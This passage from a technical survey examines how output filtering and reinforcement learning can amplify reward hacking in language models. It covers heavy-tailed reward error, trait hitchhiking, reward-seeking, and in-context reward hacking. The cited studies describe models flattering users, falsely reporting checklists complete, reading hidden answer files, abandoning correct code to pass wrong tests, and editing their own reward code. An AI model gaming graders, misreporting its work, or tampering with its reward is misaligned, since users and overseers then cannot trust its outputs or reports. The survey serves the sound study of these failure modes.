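A stricter filter always gives better data when scoring errors are normally distributed, but eventually gives worse data when they are heavy-tailed, because the highest scores then come mostly from very large errors. At the strictest setting, the kept outputs have very high scores but are no better than random ones.

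Kwa and colleagues mainly studied reinforcement learning that penalises the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. Developers use this penalty partly in the hope that a policy close to the original can't exploit the reward very far. With heavy-tailed error, it can. In the example above, the outputs with the largest errors, one in a million, have an average error of 2,000. Raising their combined probability to 0.1% adds 2 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.006. The most extreme one in ten billion have an average error of 200,000, and raising their combined probability to 0.01% adds 20 to the reward at a KL divergence of only 0.0013. This pattern continues without limit further into the tail, so some policies have arbitrarily high reward, almost no divergence and no more true quality than the original model. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality,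 loosening the penalty instead leads to better and better outputs.

This proves that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. Expert iteration can learn only from sampled outputs, and with 100 samples per prompt, an output with a probability of one in ten billion will almost never turn up. A yes-or-no verifier also limits the error to one point, so the theorem about unlimited reward doesn't apply to it. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, but they expect that future sources of reward could be worse.

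The weakest part is probably the assumption that the reward model's errors are independent of output quality. The two are often related, because the outputs a reward model overrates most may be ones written mainly to look good. The kept outputs could then be worse than the model's average output, which can't happen in the table.

### Traits that come along with success

In the cases so far, the selected behaviour itself earned the reward, but a behaviour can also become more common because it tends to occur in successful outputs. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) uses an example from biology. Male long-tailed widowbirds have tail feathers about half a metre long, a trait that spread without helping them at anything other than mating. When a researcher trimmed some males' tails and glued the feathers onto others, the males with lengthened tails mated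 more successfully, but those with shortened tails held their territories just as long.

Soubki and colleagues show that a trait's average level during training follows the *Price equation*, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe natural selection. Let s be the amount of the trait in an output, for example 1 if the output is gaming and 0 if it isn't. Let ω be the output's new probability divided by its old one. Then

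change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s).

The covariance is positive if outputs with the trait gain more probability than the average output. (A second term appears when the same output can have a different trait score after training, as with measurements of a model's internal activity. For traits that are visible in the text, it is zero.)

The new average of s is the old average of ω · s, because ω converts old probabilities into new ones. The old average of ω is 1, because both sets of probabilities add up to one. The change in the average of s is therefore the covariance of ω and s under the old probabilities. In the threshold example, ω is 5 for outputs that pass and 0 for the rest. The average of ω · s is 0.5%, so the trait rises by 0.4 percentage points, from 0.1% to 0.5%. In the next round every ω is 1, so the covariance is zero and the trait stops rising.

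Because the equation is an identity, it holds for both expert iteration and GRPO, but it can't be used to predict anything until ω is known. Soubki and colleagues computed ω by comparing the model's probabilities for the same outputs before and after each update, so their experiments test whether a modest sample is enough to estimate the covariance.

The first experiment used an artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, so everything could be calculated exactly. The reward depended only on a hidden quality score. During GRPO training, a trait positively correlated with quality became more common and a negatively correlated one became less common, although the reward function was the same in every run. If no action had the trait, it couldn't become more common.

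They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10% to 90% of the time. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses to each question. To measure sycophancy, they compared how often the model picked a particular wrong answer when the prompt suggested that answer and when it suggested a different wrong one.

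Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. The Price equation estimates closely matched the measured change. The reward had no term for agreement and never credited a wrong answer, so it reinforced agreement with a suggestion only when the suggestion was correct.

A filter that keeps correct answers would have much the same effect. Suppose a model follows the suggestion 10% of the time and otherwise guesses among four options. Suggestions are right half the time and guesses a quarter of the time, so an answer that follows the suggestion is twice as likely to pass. If the developer uses new questions in each round and the model learns only how often to use each strategy, the odds of following the suggestion double every round. The rate rises from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47% and then 64%. Unlike in the first threshold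 example, further rounds keep increasing the behaviour, because neither strategy always passes. Suggestions would offer little advantage to a model that could do the arithmetic reliably, so the danger is greatest on questions near or beyond the limit of the model's ability.

### Does gaming spread to other tasks?

The theory of selection doesn't predict what a model will do on tasks outside the training set. Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues studied this using expert iteration on GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* (2024). They built eight sets of multiple-choice tasks on which the highest-scoring answer was not the helpful, honest and harmless one.

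They used four of the sets for training. In two, the model scored by agreeing with a user's opinion or factual mistake. In the third, a person asked about an event they hadn't seen, and the model scored by confirming the person's false belief. In the fourth, the prompt listed how many points the grader would give each answer, and the highest-scoring answer was wrong.

The four held-out sets involve more serious gaming:

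- winning people's approval through an unethical action, such as using doctored photographs in an advertisement
- taking an unethical action for a reward, such as passing off somebody else's building design as original
- choosing a program that merely passes the listed tests, one of which is wrong, over a program that solves the problem
- acting as an email assistant and telling the user to ignore a message that reports the assistant's own misconduct

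The researchers first taught the model to reason in a hidden scratchpad that did not count towards the score. In each of 15 rounds, they took 100 prompts from each training set, sampled five responses to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on the best one. By the end, the model gamed the held-out tasks 2.6 times as often as before, on average. The increase ranged from one percentage point on the email task to 19 points on the task of choosing a program.

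Gaming scored one and the honest answer scored zero, so gaming always won. If the model imitated the selected outputs perfectly, five rounds of best-of-5 would raise the rate of a behaviour from 0.1% to 96% on the training prompts, and 15 rounds are far more than enough to saturate it. The increases on the held-out tasks were smaller because the behaviour generalised only partly.

GPT-4 Turbo labelled samples of the model's reasoning from before and after training, and found that the trained model also more often considered what the user or grader believed and how its answer would be evaluated. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that this explains why gaming spread to new tasks. In their account, thinking about the evaluator leads to high scores on all four training sets, so training reinforces the habit, which is also useful on new tasks. The scratchpad didn't affect the score, but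 the model still learned from the reasoning that came before high-scoring answers. The explanation is plausible, but the change in reasoning may accompany gaming without causing it.

Every prompt in this experiment was hackable, so the result is hard to apply to ordinary training. In a real dataset, most prompts reward honest work, which would reinforce habits that compete with hacking. The tasks were also easy to game because the model only had to choose between answers somebody else had written.

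Fine-tuning itself could explain some of the increase. In separate experiments using responses written by GPT-4, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that training on helpful, honest and harmless answers also increased gaming in most settings, perhaps by weakening the model's safeguards. Training on gaming answers increased it further, to between 1.3 and 2 times the rate of the best-performing comparison.

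Their best-controlled test is close to a single round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They sampled GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to questions from users who had stated an opinion, then trained one copy of the model on 500 answers that agreed with the user and another on 500 unfiltered answers. Training on the agreeable answers increased gaming on every set except the program and email tasks, which are the least like flattery, so sycophancy seems to have spread mostly to similar behaviour. The program task had shown the largest increase after expert iteration on all four training sets, which suggests that the variety of gaming in training matters as well as the amount.

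Later studies reached different conclusions about how far the effect extends. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4.1, on examples of reward hacking. The models also hacked rewards in new tasks and preferred less knowledgeable graders. GPT-4.1 also produced fantasies about dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands, although nothing in the training data was harmful.

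An Anthropic experiment from August 2026 points to a narrower effect. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) reports that Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, and that the resulting model cheated on many kinds of graded tasks. On alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading, it did no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible, they could get it to do things it otherwise refused to do.

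The two experiments differ in the model, the training method and the tasks, and any of these could explain the different results. Imitating demonstrations of gaming may teach a model something about what sort of character it is meant to be, while reinforcement learning on graded tasks may teach it how to behave when there is a grader. This explanation fits both findings, but neither establishes it.

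Good behaviour can spread in a similar way. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios targeting beneficial traits improved results on dozens of alignment tests, including some in areas the training did not cover. Developers can therefore hope for useful generalisation from the same process if the selected examples are good.

### Learning to seek the reward itself

A model that learns to work out what its grader rewards can use that strategy almost anywhere. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because a model that does what its developer wants and a model that does what its grader rewards behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants, so a filter can't separate them either.

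Højmark and colleagues test how much a model's choices depend on what it believes its grader rewards. They change its beliefs by fine-tuning, because a capable model told the grader's preferences in the prompt may recognise the test and respond accordingly. They write one collection of documents implying, for example, that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and a matching collection implying the reverse. They then train one copy of the model on each collection, give both copies the same tasks and compare their behaviour.

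They applied this to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model has promised its supervisor that it will be honest, but it can finish the work only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
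| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint could be very honest, but only when it predicted that honesty would score well. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also sided with the grader on programming style more often as the run progressed, though the strength of this trend varied between evaluations. Their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little.

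Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, before and after training that rewarded gaming. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points before the training and 86 after it. This supports the idea that learning particular tricks can lead to a general tendency to follow the grader's preferences.

The result may not hold for every model. vigji's course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), repeated the procedure on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, or its tasks may have had fewer exploitable flaws. One course project isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but it is evidence against the view that any reinforcement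 learning on graded tasks makes a model seek reward.

If breadth is the reason, the effect should depend on how varied the training is. *Physics of RL* proposes this as a hypothesis and illustrates it with a toy model in which reward-seeking starts out very unlikely but can still dominate if training is varied enough. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) offers a way to test such arguments. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines.

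Variety in the training environments can favour general strategies over specific ones. Suppose that a model uses a different trick in each environment, in 1% of its attempts there, and reasons about the grader in 0.1% of its attempts everywhere. Attempts of both kinds always pass the filter. With 10,000 samples from one environment, the kept data contains about 100 examples of the trick and 10 of reasoning about the grader. With 100 samples from each of 100 environments, it contains about one example of each trick but still 10 of reasoning about the grader. If the model learns a single habit from those ten examples, that habit has ten times as many examples as any one trick. An honest method that works everywhere gets the same advantage, so varied tasks help gaming spread only to the extent that they can be gamed in a common way.

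## One attempt or several in the same context

In the experiments so far, the model usually makes each attempt without knowing how the others went. *Multi-attempt generation* lets it learn from its failures before the developer collects any training data. One rollout goes like this:

1. The model attempts the task.
2. The verifier scores the attempt. If the score is below the reward threshold, the developer shows it to the model.
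3. The model writes a reflection on how it could do better.
4. The model tries again, with its earlier attempts, scores and reflections still in the context.
5. The rollout ends when an attempt reaches the threshold or the model runs out of attempts.
6. The developer keeps the successful episode, drops everything before it, and fine-tunes the model to produce that episode from the original prompt.

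The developer then tests the model with single attempts. If the training worked, the model now gives on its first attempt an answer that it used to reach only by trial and reflection.

If the model retries without seeing its earlier attempts, its first passing output is a random draw from q, the old policy restricted to passing outputs. Retrying then produces more examples of the same kind. When the context contains a history h of attempts, scores and reflections, the successful output comes from π(y|x, h), which can favour solutions that π(y|x) almost never produces. Best-of-n can make a behaviour at most n times as likely, but that limit doesn't apply here because the later attempts come from a different distribution.

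### Teaching a model to correct itself

A developer who wants a model that repairs its own mistakes can train on the whole rollout. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* that simple filtering works badly for this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model attempted a problem from MATH, then received a standard instruction to correct any error in its solution, without being told whether there was one.

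| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong answers made right | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Fine-tuning on successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus cases with both attempts right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The last two columns are shares of all problems. Before training, a second attempt lowered accuracy, and three rounds of fine-tuning on successful corrections didn't help. Every example in that dataset turned a wrong answer into a right one, so none showed the model when to leave an answer alone. Adding examples in which both attempts were right taught the model to change very little.

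Correcting a fixed set of mistakes is also different from correcting one's own. Kumar and colleagues trained another model on wrong programs paired with right ones. It repaired 59.8% of a set of faulty programs written by PaLM 2, but when it revised its own answers on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

Their method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second attempt and uses a KL penalty to keep first attempts close to the original model's. Otherwise, the model can score just as well by giving its best answer immediately and never changing it. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress to the second:

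second attempt's reward = r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), which uses SCoRe as a baseline, sets α to 10. Correcting a wrong answer then earns 11, keeping a right one earns 1, and spoiling a right one costs 10. If the bonus also counted towards the first attempt, the model could score higher by failing on purpose and then recovering.

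On HumanEval, SCoRe's second attempts scored 64.6%, compared with 52.4% for its first attempts. Replacing SCoRe's second training stage with STaR-style filtering lowered second-attempt accuracy on MATH from 64.4% to 58.4%. Havrilla and colleagues found expert iteration competitive with PPO for single attempts, so the choice of algorithm may matter more when the model has to learn to revise.

### Moving the correction into the first answer

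Most users want a good first answer, and training a model on both attempts doesn't necessarily produce one. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models written criticism between attempts. They found that ordinary reinforcement learning on the whole exchange improved the second answer but hardly the first, so they trained the model to give the improved answer to the original prompt, without the criticism.

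This can change what the model is learning to do. To keep the ordinary objective, the developer has to weight each retry by how likely the model was to write it without help:

average over retries of [π(y|x) / π(y|x, h)] · R(y) = average over single attempts of R(y).

This holds if retries can produce every output that single attempts can. The weights make retries just another way to estimate the single-attempt reward. A solution that is a thousand times as likely after criticism as in a single attempt counts for a thousandth as much. Without the weights, training pulls the model towards whatever it writes after criticism.

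In practice, the weights are unstable because each one is a product of ratios for every token in the answer. If each token of a 200-token answer is 5% more likely after criticism, the whole answer is about 17,000 times as likely. Song and colleagues got better results by dropping the weights and accepting the bias. Fine-tuning on successful retries, as in multi-attempt generation, is the special case with no weights and a reward of one or zero. This did worse than their preferred version, which also learns from failed retries by comparing every retry with the average first attempt.

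*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (ERL; Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows the six steps at the start of this section more closely, but with only one retry. The model attempts a task, reads the feedback, writes a reflection and tries again. ERL applies reinforcement learning to the first attempt, the reflection and the retry, then fine-tunes the model to produce successful retries without the reflection. Shi, Chen and colleagues tested the method on two puzzle games whose rules they withheld (Sokoban and FrozenLake) and on HotpotQA, where the model searches for facts and combines them. The scores are average rewards, with a maximum of 1.

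| Model | Task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | ERL | ERL without written reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-4B | FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Olmo 3 7B | FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Olmo 3 7B | HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Shi and colleagues roughly equalised compute by giving ordinary reinforcement learning ten attempts per task and ERL five first attempts and five retries. ERL's largest gain came on Sokoban with Qwen, where ordinary training almost never succeeded and so had little to reinforce. In the last column, the model saw its whole first attempt and a general instruction to improve, but wrote no reflection. On FrozenLake with Qwen, this setup did worse than not retrying.

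Reflections can also mislead the model. ERL stores successful ones for use on later tasks, but turning this memory off raised Olmo's score on Sokoban from 0.20 to 0.24. Shi and colleagues suspect that the model kept reusing inaccurate early reflections. The experiments don't show how much of ERL's gain comes from fine-tuning on the retries, since every version includes that step.

In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025) reinforce only the words of the reflection a model writes before a successful retry, not the successful answer. First attempts still improved. On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's first-try accuracy rose from 6.0% to 34.9%, and its accuracy after a reflection and retry rose from 10.2% to 45.0%. On a test of calling software functions, a trained seven-billion-parameter model reached 77.3% with two tries, slightly ahead of an untrained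 model ten times its size (76.6%).

Bensal and colleagues suggest that learning to reflect improves reasoning in general. If so, the influence of the reflections extends beyond the retries even when they are dropped from the training data. The method needs a model that can already reflect usefully, and the researchers gave up on models of around one billion parameters or fewer, which could neither answer nor reflect well enough.

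How often a retry helps also depends on the task. In *R³L* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's retries beat its first attempts 73.9% of the time on simulated household tasks but only 36.5% of the time in a simulated online shop. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the figures were 64.7% and 23.7%. These are averages over training, and in most of the setups retrying brought almost no gain at first. *R³L* also fine-tuned the models on verified corrections to keep them from losing the ability to correct their attempts.

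Feedback can also be useful without a retry. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the model recalculates the probability of each token in its original attempt with the feedback in its context. Training then moves the probabilities it assigns without the feedback towards the new ones. For agents, however, *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) reports only modest gains from a method of this kind, and proposes also training the model to predict the feedback itself.

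The closest counterpart to expert iteration, a baseline in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026), uses retries for training only if they succeed. A reflection that leads to a trick therefore counts as much as one that leads to a better method.

### Discovering gaming by reflection

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether reflection leads models to tricks they would not otherwise find. It calls multi-attempt generation "in-context reinforcement learning", because the model's behaviour changes in response to reward while its parameters stay the same. Gaming that emerges this way is called *in-context reward hacking*.

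McKee-Reid and colleagues adapted a sequence of five tasks from Denison and colleagues (2024), who had trained models on progressively worse kinds of gaming. According to McKee-Reid and colleagues, Denison's team found that models trained on simple flattery could go on to more serious deception, but speculated that the worst behaviours might be too complex for a model to discover by exploration.

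The tasks reward the model for:

- agreeing with a user's philosophical opinions
- overrating a user's poor poetry
- reporting that a checklist is complete when it isn't, although a note warns that the user will check
- doing the same with no such note
- altering the code that calculates its own reward, after a question that it has no means of answering

The first experiment involved no fine-tuning. On the checklist task with no warning, gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, never gamed in 10,240 single attempts. When it could see its reward, reflect and try again, it gamed in 2% of 512 rollouts. The larger gpt-4o gamed in 0.2% of single attempts and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, in 1.1%. With reflection, models other than gpt-4o-mini gamed in up to 97% of rollouts, and more capable models generally gamed more often and after fewer attempts. The results for the two o1 models come from only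 32 rollouts each.

Extra attempts alone can't explain the result for gpt-4o-mini. Zero cases in 10,240 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.03% (at 95% confidence). Even at that rate, the model would find the trick in only 0.3% of rollouts with ten independent attempts each, so something in the context must have made gaming more likely. The cause could be the reflection, seeing a low reward, the instruction to do better, or the record of the honest approach failing, and the experiment doesn't separate these.

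Neither model tested on the reward-code task altered the code with reflection alone. Some of the gaming on the checklist tasks may be less deliberate than it looks. The model sometimes tried to complete the missing items, even though it was too late according to the prompt. In other transcripts, the model planned in its reflection to deceive the user and then did so.

### Training on what reflection finds

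McKee-Reid and colleagues then used both kinds of rollout for expert iteration on gpt-4o-mini. They ran one round on each of the first four tasks, in order, continuing from the latest model and training only on examples from the current task. The model had one try per rollout in single-attempt generation and up to five in multi-attempt generation, where the first try to reach the threshold became a training example. They did not train the models on the task of altering the reward code, which they used only as a final test.

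Both methods had the same output-token budget for each task. A run ended early if a task produced fewer than ten examples. The researchers ran each method three times, and the table gives the number of examples in each run.

| Training task | Output tokens | Single-attempt runs | Multi-attempt runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with opinions | 100,000 | 336, 310, 282 | 91, 81, 71 |
| Overrating poetry | 500,000 | 20, 10, 59 | 70, 56, 35 |
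| False checklist, with warning | 1,500,000 | stopped, stopped, 19 | 12, 45, 5 |
| False checklist, no warning | 100,000 | stopped, stopped, 342 | 78, 144, stopped |

Two of the three single-attempt runs stopped after the poetry task for lack of data. One multi-attempt run stopped when it yielded only five examples on the next task. The researchers tested the trained models with 1,024 single attempts on each later task. Models from two of the multi-attempt runs occasionally altered the code that calculated their reward, but no model from a single-attempt run did.

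This result is striking because the model made a change that untrained gpt-4o-mini never made in 10,240 attempts, and it did so without seeing its score or reflecting during the test. But it is weak evidence that the methods differ. If the method made no difference, two tampering runs out of six would both fall in the multi-attempt group 20% of the time. If we count only the three runs that finished all the training tasks, and assume both tampering runs were among them, the same split would happen by chance a third of the time.

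McKee-Reid and colleagues write in the workshop abstract of *Honesty to Subterfuge* that using reflection in expert iteration "increases" the tendency to learn gaming. In the longer paper they write "may increase", which fits the evidence better. They also note that they used one small model and default training settings, and that sampling makes runs highly variable.

Under the default settings, the runs differed in the number of passes over the training data as well as in how the developers had generated it. One multi-attempt run made eight passes over its 12 examples of the checklist task with a warning, while another made three passes over 45. A model trained many times on a few examples may memorise their wording.

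As in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' experiment, only gaming earns a high score on the training tasks. On ordinary tasks, reflection should also help the model find honest solutions, so its effect depends on whether it helps more with those or with gaming.

In the earlier threshold example, 19.9% of attempts pass honestly and 0.1% pass by gaming, so gaming makes up 0.5% of the kept data. If every failed attempt gets one retry, with a 30% chance of honest success and a 2% chance of gaming, gaming makes up 3.7% of all the kept examples. If the chance of gaming on a retry stays at 0.1%, the share falls to 0.4%, because reflection has raised only the rate of honest success. Retries raise the share of gaming only if the ratio of gaming to honest success is higher on retries than on first attempts.

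Denison and colleagues also trained models on a version of the tasks where they could score well without gaming. McKee-Reid and colleagues report that the results were qualitatively very similar, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to tasks that reward only gaming. But that experiment didn't compare single attempts with retries.

### More examples or different ones

Multi-attempt generation could increase gaming because it finds more passing examples, or because those examples have different content. The dataset sizes are evidence against the simplest version of the first explanation. On the opinion task, single attempts produced nearly four times as many examples per token, since the model often agreed with the user on the first try, while retries and reflections use up tokens. The single-attempt run that finished the sequence produced no tampering, even though it had 702 examples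 in total, compared with 251 and 326 for the multi-attempt runs that finished.

Retries may still have helped runs get through the sequence by producing more examples on tasks where single attempts produced too few. On the poetry task, multi-attempt runs averaged 54 examples, compared with 30 for single-attempt runs. Two multi-attempt runs finished the sequence, compared with only one single-attempt run. A model that has trained on all four tasks has had more practice at serious gaming, so some of the difference could come from how far the runs got.

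Even when the number of examples is the same, their content could also differ. A retry may include reasoning from the reflection about what earns a high score, and fine-tuning would teach the model to begin with that reasoning. Retries could change which prompts enter the data. If the model disagrees with one user and agrees with another, single attempts produce an example only from the second conversation, but on a retry the model may flatter the first user too, which adds an example from that conversation. The checklist tasks have a single prompt each, so retries can't change which prompts are included within a task.

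To tell these explanations apart, a developer could start both methods from the same checkpoint and generate data until each had the same number of examples for every task, using the same prompts where possible. The developer would then train both models on all four tasks with the same settings, over many more than three runs. If the multi-attempt models still tampered more, the content of the examples would have to be the cause. Training on 50, 100 and 300 examples from each method would separately measure the effect of quantity.

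Two other comparisons would help to identify the cause:

- **Five attempts with no memory.** The model would get the same number of tries but see no earlier attempts, rewards or reflections. The examples should then resemble those from single attempts.
- **Retries without reflection.** The model would see its earlier attempts and scores but write nothing about them. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that this would find fewer successes, but it isn't clear whether gaming would fall as much as honest success.

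The main obstacle is the number of attempts needed. Untrained gpt-4o-mini produced no examples of the checklist tricks in 10,240 single attempts, so collecting a matching number of examples this way would require either far more attempts or a checkpoint that already games occasionally. Song and colleagues' weights would avoid this in principle, but they would be close to zero for any trick found only through reflection.

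### Evidence from newer models

No published study seems to have replicated this training comparison on a newer model. Later studies cover parts of it, mostly by testing what models do after several attempts or tasks in the same context.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, with a record of all the earlier games in the context. The correct answer was in a hidden file that the models could find, and reading it counted as gaming the task. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often played several games before they first read the file. After that, they almost always read it again. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 never read it in this setup.

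A rollout like this could supply many gaming examples from one discovery. McKee-Reid and colleagues' method stops the rollout at the first success, so each discovery adds one example to the training data. If a developer instead kept every winning game from a ten-game rollout, a model that found the file in the third game could contribute up to eight examples.

Roth and colleagues also found that most models gamed more often as the tasks got harder. In multi-attempt generation, the extra attempts go to tasks the model has failed, which are mostly the hard ones. Forbidding gaming in the prompt reduced it but did not eliminate it. But this part of the study used single games, so the instruction might have a different effect once a model has failed repeatedly.

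Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, studied a less deliberate kind of in-context reward hacking. They gave models programming problems in which two of the visible tests were wrong and, after each attempt, showed them a test their program had failed. The tests used for the final score were correct. All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, became less accurate over repeated attempts, whereas Claude had kept improving when the feedback was correct. The models often abandoned correct programs to satisfy the wrong tests, usually by reinterpreting the problem so that the tests appeared to make sense. This may reflect misplaced trust in the tests more than an attempt to cheat.

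When Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach models to improve programs after feedback, the models made more hacking errors on the faulty problems. The number rose from 229 to 855 for Qwen3 8B and from 61 to 196 for a DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size. The researchers counted the errors with GPT-5, whose judgments had matched their own on 47 of 50 examples.

The reward came from hidden tests that were correct, so it didn't directly favour these errors. But the feedback during training was generally right, so following it usually helped. Soubki and colleagues' models learned to follow users' suggestions in much the same way. When Chen and colleagues added examples with wrong feedback to the training data, the counts fell to 85 for Qwen and 119 for the other model. Qwen then did slightly worse on a separate programming test, perhaps because it had become too reluctant to act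 on feedback.

These models had the feedback in their context when they made the errors. The study therefore shows that training can strengthen gaming within a series of attempts. McKee-Reid and colleagues were testing whether gaming carries over to the first attempt, which this study does not show.

The risk also varies widely between models. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents that use software tools, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rates for gpt-4o-mini and the o1 models from 2024 are therefore a poor guide to how often a current model would find an exploit.

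*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures the effect of feedback more directly, using software problems whose tests no legitimate solution can pass. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. On ordinary versions of the problems, it raised the pass rate from 80% to 83%. Both increases are much smaller than the one McKee-Reid and colleagues saw with some models, partly because the models in *ImpossibleBench* already cheated so often with a single submission.

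The researchers also gave models a way to stop and ask for human help when a task seemed impossible. This cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. A developer could offer the same option in multi-attempt generation and leave the abandoned tasks out of the training set. Without this option, a model given an impossible task keeps getting new attempts until it games the test or runs out of attempts.

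## Generating with one prompt and training with another

In multi-attempt generation, the model trains on an answer without the reflection that helped to produce it. McKee-Reid and colleagues removed text that the model had written itself, but a developer can also add and then remove instructions, worked examples or even the correct answer. In this method, called *context distillation*, the prompt includes the extra text during generation but not during training, so the model learns to respond to the plain prompt as if the text were still there.

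### Context distillation

The original purpose was to save space. A long prompt takes up part of the context window and requires computation every time the model runs. Fine-tuning on the prompt's text is a poor substitute for keeping the prompt in context. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a prompt that counts up to 63. A model with this prompt in its context predicts 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on the same text is not particularly likely to start at 64, although it will continue the count if its input begins one.

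Askell and colleagues instead minimise

KL(p₀(X|C) ‖ p(X)),

where C is the prompt, X is the text that follows it, p₀ is the original model and p is the model in training. Sampling from the prompted model and fine-tuning on the samples without the prompt minimises the same quantity on average. According to *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024), the prompt they distilled contained fourteen conversations with a consistently well-behaved assistant.

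*Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) extends this to reasoning. The model first answers a prompt that contains detailed instructions, using a scratchpad for its working. Fine-tuning then pairs a much simpler prompt with only the final answer, so the model learns to answer without writing out its working.

Expert iteration adds a filter. Write c for the extra text and q_c for the distribution of outputs that the model writes with c in its prompt and that pass. An earlier result says how far any policy that always passes is from the old one, and here it gives

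KL(q_c ‖ π) = −log Z(x) + KL(q_c ‖ q).

As before, π is the old policy under the plain prompt, Z(x) is its pass rate, and q is what the developer would get by filtering π's samples. The last term measures everything the extra text changed *among the passing outputs*, such as the method, the style or the reasoning before the answer, and checking the final answer does not reduce it.

### Showing the model the answer

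STaR's rationalization is context distillation with the correct answer as the extra text. In Zelikman and colleagues' experiments, how much it helped depended on the task. On CommonsenseQA, it brought another 8.5% of the training questions into the dataset and raised accuracy by 3.7 points. On GSM8K, it added only 0.5% of the questions, and accuracy rose from 10.1% to 10.7%. The effect was clearest on addition problems. After one round with rationalization, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32%. The model also learned sums of several lengths at once, whereas without rationalization it made little progress on longer sums until it had learned the shorter ones.

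In principle, a hint could replace rejection sampling at no cost. Let r be a piece of reasoning and y* the correct answer. Filtering keeps r with a probability proportional to

π(r|x) · π(y*|x, r),

the chance that the model writes this reasoning times the chance that the reasoning leads it to y*. By Bayes' rule, this is also the probability of the reasoning given that the answer turned out to be y*. If a model responded to the hint with perfect Bayesian inference, it would write exactly the solutions that survive the filter, and it wouldn't need the failed attempts.

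Instead of doing this calculation, real models write something that looks like an explanation of a known answer, which may be reasoning that nobody would produce without already knowing the answer. The accept-or-reject step in Karan and colleagues' rewriting method corrects for this kind of gap. Zelikman and colleagues found correct answers with circular reasoning, in which the model stated that the answer must have the property in the question, asserted that its chosen option had it, and gave no further reasoning.

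Wrong reasoning can also lead to a correct answer without a hint, especially when guessing is easy. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) applied STaR to logic puzzles with LLaMA 13B and found that training on every solution with a correct answer taught the model bad reasoning that generalised poorly. Keeping only solutions whose reasoning a logic tool had certified raised accuracy to as much as 86%, but few subjects have such a tool.

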